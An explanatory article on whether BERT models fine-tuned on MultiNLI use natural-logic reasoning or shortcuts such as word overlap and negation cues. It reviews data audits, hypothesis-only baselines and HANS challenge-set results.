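# Do fine-tuned BERT models reason or use shortcuts in natural language inference?

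## The inference task, the models and the two explanations

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system picks one of three labels: *entailment* if a true premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes the hypothesis false, and *neutral* if it does neither. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, scores well on this task after further training on a few hundred thousand labelled pairs. Researchers disagree about how it does this. One explanation is that the trained model works out how the words of the two sentences are related in meaning, takes account of words such as "not", and combines this information by a general rule. The other is that it has learned shortcuts that happen to give the right label most of the time, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

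### The sentence pairs

Most of the training data comes from two collections. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any earlier resource of the type. The premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions without the photographs and wrote three new ones for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" the instructions offered these examples:

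- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The two captions contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, since some dogs can run while others sit on a couch. The workers had to assume that they did. Without such an assumption, as Bowman and colleagues point out, a boat sinking in the Pacific does not contradict a boat sinking in the Atlantic. NLI is also looser than logic in that the workers could use what they knew about the world, and a hypothesis counts as entailed if an ordinary reader would accept it based on the premise.

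*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to other kinds of English. Its dataset, MultiNLI (or MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, government documents and travel guides, and average 22 words, against 14 in SNLI. Only five genres appear in the training data, so there are separate test scores for those genres (*matched*) and for the other five (*mismatched*). As before, a worker wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, which keeps the three labels balanced. Both contradictions among the paper's six sample pairs have a negated hypothesis (one is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all"), an early hint that the way people make up false sentences might leave cues to the label.

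Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label became the official one. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 88.7% of the time. The second figure is slightly high because each worker's own label counts towards the majority, but it gives an idea of what a very good score on MultiNLI looks like.

### How BERT labels a pair

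BERT takes the two sentences as a single string. A tokenizer cuts the text into words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, puts a special token called CLS (for "classification") at the front, and adds a separator after each sentence. Each token then gets a starting vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors that represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the premise or the hypothesis.

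Twelve layers then update these vectors in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) explain in *A Primer in BERTology* that a head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The more closely one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value goes into the first token's new vector. The layer combines the outputs of its 12 heads, passes them through a further small network, and adds the result to the token's previous vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Attention in BERT runs in both directions and across the separator, so the state for "flowers" in the hypothesis can take in information about "plants" in the premise from the first layer on.

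The model predicts the label using only the final hidden state of the CLS token. A classifier multiplies this vector by a weight matrix with one row per label and converts the three resulting scores into probabilities. Information about word meanings or negation can therefore affect the prediction only if it reaches the CLS vector by the last layer.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. In pretraining, they hid 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained the network to predict them. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. This stage used no entailment labels. Fine-tuning then continues training the network on labelled pairs, for three passes over the data in their experiments. It changes all 110 million parameters of the base model and adds only the classifier's weights, which number 2,304 (3 × 768) for NLI.

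Knowledge of word meanings may well be in the network before any training on NLI examples, and fine-tuning may mostly add a way to use that knowledge or bypass it. "BERT" refers to the pretrained network that fine-tuning starts from. Copies fine-tuned on MultiNLI, fine-tuned on SNLI, or given extra training on logical examples are different networks, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

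After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT-base labelled 84.6% of the matched test pairs correctly and 83.4% of the mismatched ones. Always guessing the most common label gives about 36%. One of the simpler models that Williams and colleagues tried represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order and with it the information about who did what to whom. That model reached 64.8%, more than half of the way from guessing to BERT's score.

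### Monotonicity and natural logic

To ask whether BERT follows a structured procedure, we first need to specify the procedure. Semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning, has a well-developed candidate.

The inference task starts from pairs of words in which one is more specific than the other. "Flower" is a *hyponym* of "plant", and "plant" is a *hypernym* of "flower". A plain sentence that is true stays true when a word is replaced by its hypernym. Anyone who dances also moves, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses the direction, so "not move" entails "not dance", but someone who is not dancing may still be moving in some other way. A context that keeps the direction of entailment is *upward monotone*, and one that reverses it is *downward monotone*.

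*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) defines monotonicity in terms of functions. For words, x ≤ y means that x is at least as specific as y, and for sentences it means that x entails y. A context f is monotone if x ≤ y guarantees f(x) ≤ f(y), and antitone (their term for downward monotone) if x ≤ y guarantees f(y) ≤ f(x). The minus sign in arithmetic is antitone, since 3 is less than 4 but −4 is less than −3. Many words besides "not" have such effects. "Every" is antitone in its first slot and monotone in its second, so "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails both "Every brave aardvark sees a hyena" and "Every aardvark sees a carnivore". "Most" is neither monotone nor antitone in its first slot. Two reversals cancel, as two minus signs do. "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because "without" reverses the relation between "pants"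 and "clothes" and "nobody" reverses it back.

*Natural logic* refers to systems that derive entailments this way, without first translating the sentences into a formal language. The idea goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, and MacCartney and Manning turned it into a computer procedure in *An extended model of natural logic*. Their method lists the edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis and finds the relation in meaning that each edit creates, often using WordNet, a database of word relations, for nouns and verbs. It then passes each relation up through the sentence, reversing it wherever a downward monotone word has scope over it, and joins the results. For example, the premise "Stimpy is a cat" entails the hypothesis "Stimpy is not a poodle", and three edits lead from one to the other. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives two sentences that cannot both be true. Inserting "not" turns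 that exclusion into an entailment, from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a dog". Replacing "dog" with "poodle" makes the word more specific, which would normally break the entailment but preserves it under "not".

NatLog, a program based on natural logic, got 70% of the single-premise problems right in FraCaS, a test suite that groups its problems by semantic phenomenon, and 87% in the sections where natural logic applies. It got 59% on RTE3, which has longer, more natural premises and only two labels. Much everyday inference depends on paraphrase or on facts about time, which natural logic does not cover, so natural logic alone could not explain BERT's 84% on MultiNLI. The claim that BERT "does logic" is more defensible if it means that BERT computes something like natural logic on the pairs where word relations and negation determine the label.

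### The INFER procedure

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, reduced natural logic to about the smallest case that still involves a combination. Their dataset, MoNLI, consists of pairs that differ in one word, which a hypernym or hyponym replaces, with or without "not" governing it. A procedure they call INFER labels every such pair correctly:

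1. Find the relation between the two words that differ, and store it in a variable, *lexrel*. The value is *forward* if the premise has the more specific word and *reverse* if it has the more general one.
2. Check whether the pair contains "not".
3. If it does, return the opposite of *lexrel*. If it does not, return *lexrel* as it stands.

A result of *forward* means entailment and a result of *reverse* means neutral.

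If the premise is "The three children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis is "The three children are not holding flowers", the premise has the more general word, so *lexrel* is *reverse*. Because the pair contains "not", INFER reverses this to *forward*, and the label is entailment. This is correct, since children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers either. If the two sentences are swapped, *lexrel* is *forward*, INFER returns *reverse* because of the "not", and the label is neutral. This is also correct, because children who are not holding flowers might be holding ferns.

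If "not" is removed from both sentences, step 3 leaves *lexrel* unchanged and the two labels swap. With "The three children are holding plants" as the premise and "The three children are holding flowers" as the hypothesis, *lexrel* is *reverse*, so the label is neutral. If the premise and hypothesis are exchanged, *lexrel* is *forward* and the label is entailment.

INFER is a *symbolic procedure* because it stores the relation between two words in a variable, *lexrel*. The rule for "not" depends only on which of two values *lexrel* has, not on the words "plants" and "flowers" themselves. The same rule therefore works for pugs and dogs, or for any other words whose relation step 1 can find. A network that worked this way would have an internal state that plays the role of *lexrel*, and changing that state would change the answer predictably.

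INFER is also cruder than natural logic, in which the effect of "not" depends on what it governs. INFER checks only whether "not" is present. "The child who is not smiling is holding flowers" entails "The child who is not smiling is holding plants", but INFER would reverse the relation because of the "not" and return neutral. This never matters on MoNLI, since Geiger and colleagues placed the changed word under the negation whenever there was one. But a network could run INFER faithfully and still lack a general grasp of negation.

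### What each explanation predicts

The opposition between reasoning and shortcuts is too coarse to test, and it helps to split it into four.

The simplest shortcut is a *heuristic*, a rule based on surface features that often gives the right label but is not valid. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate one with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model may label this pair entailment because it has processed the passive correctly, or merely because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" distinguishes the two explanations. It contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap will still predict entailment. A model might also rely on cue words. For example, "not" is common in the contradictions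 of NLI training sets, so a model might predict contradiction whenever "not" occurs.

A model might also carry out only part of INFER, computing the relation between the words but failing to reverse it under "not". Such a model uses the meanings of the words but treats every context as upward monotone. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) reports that models trained on benchmarks such as MultiNLI tend to behave this way.

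Another possible explanation is the full procedure, including the reversal. The four versions of the sentence about the children show how much these explanations differ. The overlap column is based on a loose heuristic for which sharing all but one word is enough.

| Premise → hypothesis | Word overlap | "Not" as a cue | Word relation, negation ignored | Full procedure (correct label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
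| not holding plants → not holding flowers | entailment | contradiction | neutral | entailment |
| not holding flowers → not holding plants | entailment | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| holding plants → holding flowers | entailment | no prediction | neutral | neutral |
| holding flowers → holding plants | entailment | no prediction | entailment | entailment |

A model that relies on overlap and a model that ignores negation both get two of the four right, so their overall scores are the same, but they make different errors. The one that relies on overlap cannot distinguish the two directions of a pair, so it is right half the time with or without "not". The one that ignores negation gets every plain pair right and every negated pair wrong. A score near zero on the negated pairs, far below chance, can therefore be evidence of knowledge, because a model has to know that flowers are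 plants to get these pairs wrong so reliably.

The remaining explanation is a mixture, in which the model follows something like INFER for some words or sentence types and uses heuristics for others. This is plausible because nobody designed the network to use a single method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a collection of heuristics matched models' behaviour in comparing quantities better than the alternatives did, but it allows that the same model could also use exact computation. Almost any score fits a mixture, so the explanation is testable only if someone predicts beforehand which inputs the model will handle by each method. For instance, they might predict that the model will reverse the relation for animals but fail to do so for musical instruments.

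### Behaviour and algorithm

A model that correctly labels all four pairs, and thousands like them, might be running INFER. It might instead hold something like a long list of the right labels for each pair of words, with and without "not". Geiger and colleagues raise this possibility, so they kept the words in their training examples separate from those in their test examples to make such a list useless. Even then, they regard success as weak evidence, because no formal result connects passing such a test with having a particular internal structure.

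The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to present-day systems. The *computational* level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach its answers. The *implementation* level covers how those are physically realised, in BERT's case by vectors, weights and attention heads. INFER and the long list give the same answer for every pair on the list, but they are different algorithms. Accuracy measures input-output behaviour, while the dispute about BERT is over which algorithm it uses.

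Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two whole models may also behave identically even though one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics. NLI is one of their main examples. The difference shows up only when the inputs change or when someone examines the models' internal computations.

Behaviour is better evidence against an explanation than for one. A model that gets every negated pair wrong is not running INFER on those pairs, but its failure could have several causes. Ku and colleagues recall the distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A BERT model that answers as if "not" were absent may have no usable record of the negation, or may have one in its hidden states that the classifier does not use. It might also be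 able to learn the rule from a few hundred examples that its training data happened to lack. Distinguishing these possibilities takes different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data audits | Count patterns in the training pairs | Which shortcuts would have earned the right label in training? |
| Challenge tests | Build pairs on which a heuristic and the correct rule disagree | Which explanation fits the model's answers? |
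| Changes to training | Add, remove or reweight examples | Does a failure come from the data or from the limits of the network? |
| Probes | Train a small classifier on hidden states | Is the word relation or the negation recoverable from a given state? |
| Interchange interventions | Replace a hidden state with the one from another input | Does the label change as the procedure predicts? |
| Ablation | Switch off attention heads or other components | Which components does a given ability depend on? |
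| Formal results | Prove what follows from a successful intervention | Could a different algorithm have produced the same result? |

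## What the MultiNLI training data reward

Fine-tuning rewards a correct answer equally whether it comes from a valid inference or from a cue that correlates with the label. One way to study the dispute is therefore to count how often such cues match the labels in the training data, without testing BERT, and several groups have done this. In MultiNLI, negation words in the hypothesis are associated with contradiction, though not very reliably. Word overlap between the two sentences is associated with entailment, and when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, the label is entailment about nine times in ten.

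### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Someone who sees only the hypothesis should have little idea whether it follows from the premise. Two groups tested this by training classifiers on hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a recurrent neural network that processes words in order. Both classifiers scored far above the *majority baseline*, the score from always guessing the most common label.

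| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The InferSent figures for MultiNLI are for the development sets.) The hypothesis alone reveals less about the label in MultiNLI than in SNLI, perhaps because MultiNLI covers more genres. Still, 55.5% is only about nine points below the 64.8% that Williams and colleagues got from a model that saw both sentences and added up the word vectors in each.

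Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores *annotation artifacts* and trace them to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers who had to write three sentences quickly relied on a few strategies. For the SNLI caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed sentence replaces the details with "at least three people", the neutral one adds a purpose, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction adds "not". The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. Their example about two dogs in a field used the words "animals", "outdoors" and "couch", all of which are among the words that help predict SNLI labels.

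Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people judged existing pairs, the classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. The pattern isn't fully consistent, though, because on one automatically generated dataset the classifier scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for systems that saw both premise and hypothesis.

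Careless workers are not the whole explanation for these artifacts either. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then fine-tuned BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. BERT reached 86–96% accuracy, against 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same premises. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Writing false sentences on demand seems to produce artifacts whether a person or a model does it, and BERT learns them easily when it sees only the hypothesis.

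### Negation words as a sign of contradiction

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word *w* and each label *c* in the training set:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ p(*w*, *c*) / (p(*w*) p(*c*)) ]

Here p(*w*, *c*) is the probability that the word and the label occur together. If the two were unrelated, it would equal p(*w*) times p(*c*), and the PMI would be log 1 = 0. The ratio inside the logarithm equals p(*c* | *w*) / p(*c*), so a positive PMI means that the label is more common among hypotheses with the word than among hypotheses in general. Rare words can get a high PMI by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to the counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

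For contradiction, the words with high PMI include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as small programs, ran the programs on 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs with the three labels in equal numbers, and kept ten patterns that passed statistical tests. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. These words appear in 31.6% of contradiction hypotheses, and 53% of the hypotheses that contain one are contradictions. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI is ln(0.53/(1/3)), or about 0.46. The percentages also imply that about 14% of entailment and neutral hypotheses contain a negation word.

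A model that predicted contradiction whenever it saw "not" would be right in a little more than half of those cases. That beats guessing, but "not" is a much weaker cue than the best ones in SNLI, where every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). In MultiNLI, even the most common of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appears in only 7.6% of contradictions. Negation has nonetheless become the standard example of a cue in this dataset. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) follows the now standard practice of dividing MultiNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.

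The artifacts of entailment can also reflect real relations between words. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI are full of general words such as "animal" and "instrument", because workers replaced "dog" or "guitar" with a hypernym. A model could exploit this by treating "animal" as a sign of entailment whatever the premise, but a model that worked out that a dog is an animal would get the same reward. Gururangan and colleagues give this overlap as a reason not to simply delete the easy examples. Deletion can also create new artifacts. If all contradictions with "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels.

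### Shared words as a sign of entailment

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict three versions of the overlap heuristic. Under the *lexical overlap* heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the *subsequence* heuristic, it entails only hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise, and under the *constituent* heuristic, only stretches that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before, so each count in the table below includes the counts in the rows under it.

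| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The ratios are lopsided, but all 2,419 pairs in the first row make up only 0.6% of the training pairs, so a model could ignore complete overlap and lose very little accuracy. The heuristic would help more if it were a matter of degree. Ravuru and Srivastava looked at pairs in which the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence. Entailment is the right label for 54% of these pairs, which include 39% of all entailments. A model that learned that more overlap makes entailment more likely would gain accuracy on a large part of the data, and it would be most confident where the overlap is complete.

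Workers probably created this pattern by deleting words from the premise, which is an easy way to write an entailment. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, and they report similar trends in MultiNLI. Few people would think of writing a non-entailed hypothesis this way, such as "Alice believes Mary" when asked for something false about "Alice believes Mary is lying". McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, conjecture that this is why such pairs are missing from the training data and from the test data that might have exposed the problem.

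Even the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic do less to discourage shortcuts than their number suggests, because 133 of them can be solved with another shortcut. In these pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could label them correctly by understanding negation, but it could also keep the overlap heuristic and predict contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation word. Training on these pairs does not favor the first solution over the second.

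There is some evidence that models use shortcuts. McCoy and Linzen trained five recurrent networks (not BERT) on MultiNLI and tested them on 88 pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". The networks were right on 3–24% of the pairs. Most of the pairs they got right had an irrelevant negation word in the premise, like the "no" in this example. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, accuracy fell to 0–3%.

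That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Pairs like this require attention to sentence structure, but a model could get all of them wrong without visibly changing its overall score.

### How often negation matters to the label

Training can reward a model for learning INFER's last step, the reversal under "not", only if some training pairs have negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 such pairs in SNLI. MultiNLI has about 18,000, or roughly 4% of the dataset.

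In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found negation in 22.6% of MultiNLI sentences, well within the 9–30% range they found in ordinary English. They found it in only 1.2% of SNLI sentences, because SNLI is built from image captions, which describe what is in a picture. They then took 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and called the negation unimportant if removing it would not change the label. For example, the "no" in "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" is unimportant when the hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton.

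| Label | Unimportant negations, SNLI | Unimportant negations, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

In MultiNLI, then, negation usually matters only when the label is contradiction, which is also when the crude rule "negation means contradiction" gives the right answer. The samples are small, especially for single labels, but the differences between labels are large. (Negation matters even less in some other language tasks. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found that 97.7% of the negations they checked in QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with possible answers, were unimportant.)

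Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the thing negated in one sentence has a counterpart in the other, and whether that counterpart is negated too. When there was a counterpart, it was negated in two thirds of MultiNLI's entailments but in under 3% of its contradictions. In one of their entailments, a broadcaster "insists it's not commercial" in the premise and "insists it is not commercial" in the hypothesis. A model can do well on such pairs without reversing any word relation, by predicting entailment when both sentences are negated and contradiction when only one is. Given the children who are not holding flowers, a model following this rule would conclude that they are not holding plants, which is the mistake INFER avoids.

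None of these figures gives the number of MultiNLI pairs in which a word under a negation is replaced by a more general or more specific one. Geiger and colleagues caution that the 18,000 pairs might not contain the kind of reasoning they were looking for. The data clearly reward knowing that dogs are animals, but it is uncertain how much they reward knowing how "not" affects that relation, and it may be very little.

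### Whether models use the cues

An audit shows which shortcuts were available, but not whether a trained model used them, and early papers sometimes conflated the two. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then tested three systems that predate BERT. The best, DIIN, scored 87.6% on the easy half of matched MultiNLI and 64.1% on the hard half. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but a model that used only the cues fastText found would get every hard pair wrong. DIIN got nearly two thirds of them right, so it must also have used something else.

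Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) press this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They argue that a person who had to learn the task from hypotheses alone would also learn the artifacts, but might still do the task properly when given both sentences. They took 300 SNLI test pairs whose label a simple model could guess, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. Changing the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara turns the pair from a contradiction into an entailment. After fine-tuning on SNLI, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more pretraining, gave the new label 73% of the time on average. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when a neutral pair became an entailment.

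This is good evidence that the model did not ignore the premise, at least on SNLI. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that whether models ignore part of the input depends on the task and the data, and that some models trained on full inputs may still rely mainly on one part. But using the premise does not show that a model reasons, because the overlap heuristic also uses the premise when it counts the words the two sentences share. Srikanth and Rudinger likewise call use of the full input a necessary condition for inference and leave the sufficient conditions open.

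Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, depends on the ten patterns from their audit. They had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, had a second language model check the result, and measured how far BERT's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 percentage points on average. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT, but only six did for RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

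The pattern that failed for both was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest link to its label of all ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model need not come to rely on a strong correlation in the data. That may be right, but the average fall was 7 points, about the same as for negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. The other figures also need caution, because rewriting a sentence changes more than one thing about it, and the rewrites often removed several patterns at once. The falls are therefore upper limits on what any single cue contributes. Even at face value, a fall of 8 points is far less than one would expect if BERT recognised contradictions mainly by their negation words.

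## Tests of word overlap and sentence structure

A model that relies on shared words can do well on MultiNLI's own test pairs, because crowd workers wrote them in the same way as the training pairs. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a *challenge set*, which is a test that includes pairs on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong label. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT-base correctly labeled nearly all HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right label, but only about one in eight where they give the wrong one.

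This is strong evidence that BERT did not use sentence structure on most of the pairs it got wrong. It is weaker evidence that BERT followed a particular rule about shared words, because its accuracy varies widely between sentence types and between fine-tuned copies.

### How HANS works

HANS tests the three overlap heuristics whose support in the training data McCoy and colleagues counted:

| Heuristic | The hypothesis is | Where it succeeds | Where it fails |
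|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

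The three heuristics are nested. "The actor slept" is a clause of its premise, so it is also an unbroken stretch of the premise and uses only the premise's words. All three heuristics therefore predict entailment. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken stretch of its premise but not a grammatical unit, because "the lawyer" is the object of "near", so only the two broader heuristics apply. McCoy and colleagues classified each pair under the narrowest heuristic that covers it.

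The pairs in HANS come from 30 templates, such as "The N1 P the N2 V" → "The N2 V", where N, P and V stand for a noun, a preposition and a verb. Each heuristic has ten templates, and it gives the right label for five of them and the wrong label for the other five. Each template has 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 in total, half of them entailments.

Templates also let McCoy and colleagues control the vocabulary. If a premise said that a student read a book, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. To prevent this, they chose words so that every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, or a plausible object of every verb that takes one. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each sentence pattern the test requires. If "believe" took only noun objects in the training data, a model would have little basis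 for judging that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer".

HANS has two labels, *entailment* and *non-entailment*, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but many readers would infer that the actor did not, which suggests contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label of the usual three and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead made little difference, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability.

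### BERT and three older models

McCoy and colleagues compared BERT-base with three models that had no pretraining like BERT's, and trained all four on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and has no information about their order. ESIM is a recurrent network that processes the words in sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence and combines phrases as the tree dictates. These were the results in 2019:

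| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's results on HANS, split by label, show that it was not guessing, even though its average accuracy of about 55% is close to chance.

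ESIM uses word order but did no better than a model that does not. SPINN had the lowest MultiNLI score but did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the subsequence and constituent pairs. McCoy and colleagues infer that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a model with built-in grammatical structure can use it. SPINN's gain was small, however, and it was still wrong on about nine in ten of these pairs. BERT did best on lexical overlap, perhaps because it makes more use of word order, but its pretraining on billions of words may matter more than its architecture.

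### Results by sentence type

BERT's few successes came mostly from certain templates. The table gives its accuracy on the 15 types of non-entailed pair, along with results for another copy of BERT-base that Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned on MultiNLI in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*.

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | McCoy and colleagues | Chien and Kalita |
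|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 73% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 25% | 75% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 18% | 50% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 39% | 72% |
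| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% |
| **Subsequence** | | | |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 2% | 2% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6% | 29% |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 1% | 13% |
| The senators paid in the office danced | The senators paid in the office | 0% | 2% |
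| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived | The actors presented the doctors | 10% | 1% |
| **Constituent** | | | |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 49% | 77% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 0% | 0% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 22% | 30% |
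| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 1% | 0% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 8% | 8% |

The matching entailed pairs suggest that BERT's 39% on conjunctions does not reflect partial knowledge of structure. BERT predicted entailment for 77% of the conjunction pairs where that was correct, such as the premise "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with the hypothesis "The secretaries saw the actors", and for 61% of those where it was not, so it distinguished the two only weakly.

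The results on conditionals are more favourable to BERT. It predicted entailment for practically every pair in which a word like "because" introduced the clause being tested, but for only about half of those with "if", "unless" and similar words. That difference must come from the words themselves. Yet BERT always predicted entailment for the other clause of a conditional, which is not entailed either. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail that the lawyer danced. BERT may have learned to reject a clause that directly follows "if" without learning how the whole sentence works.

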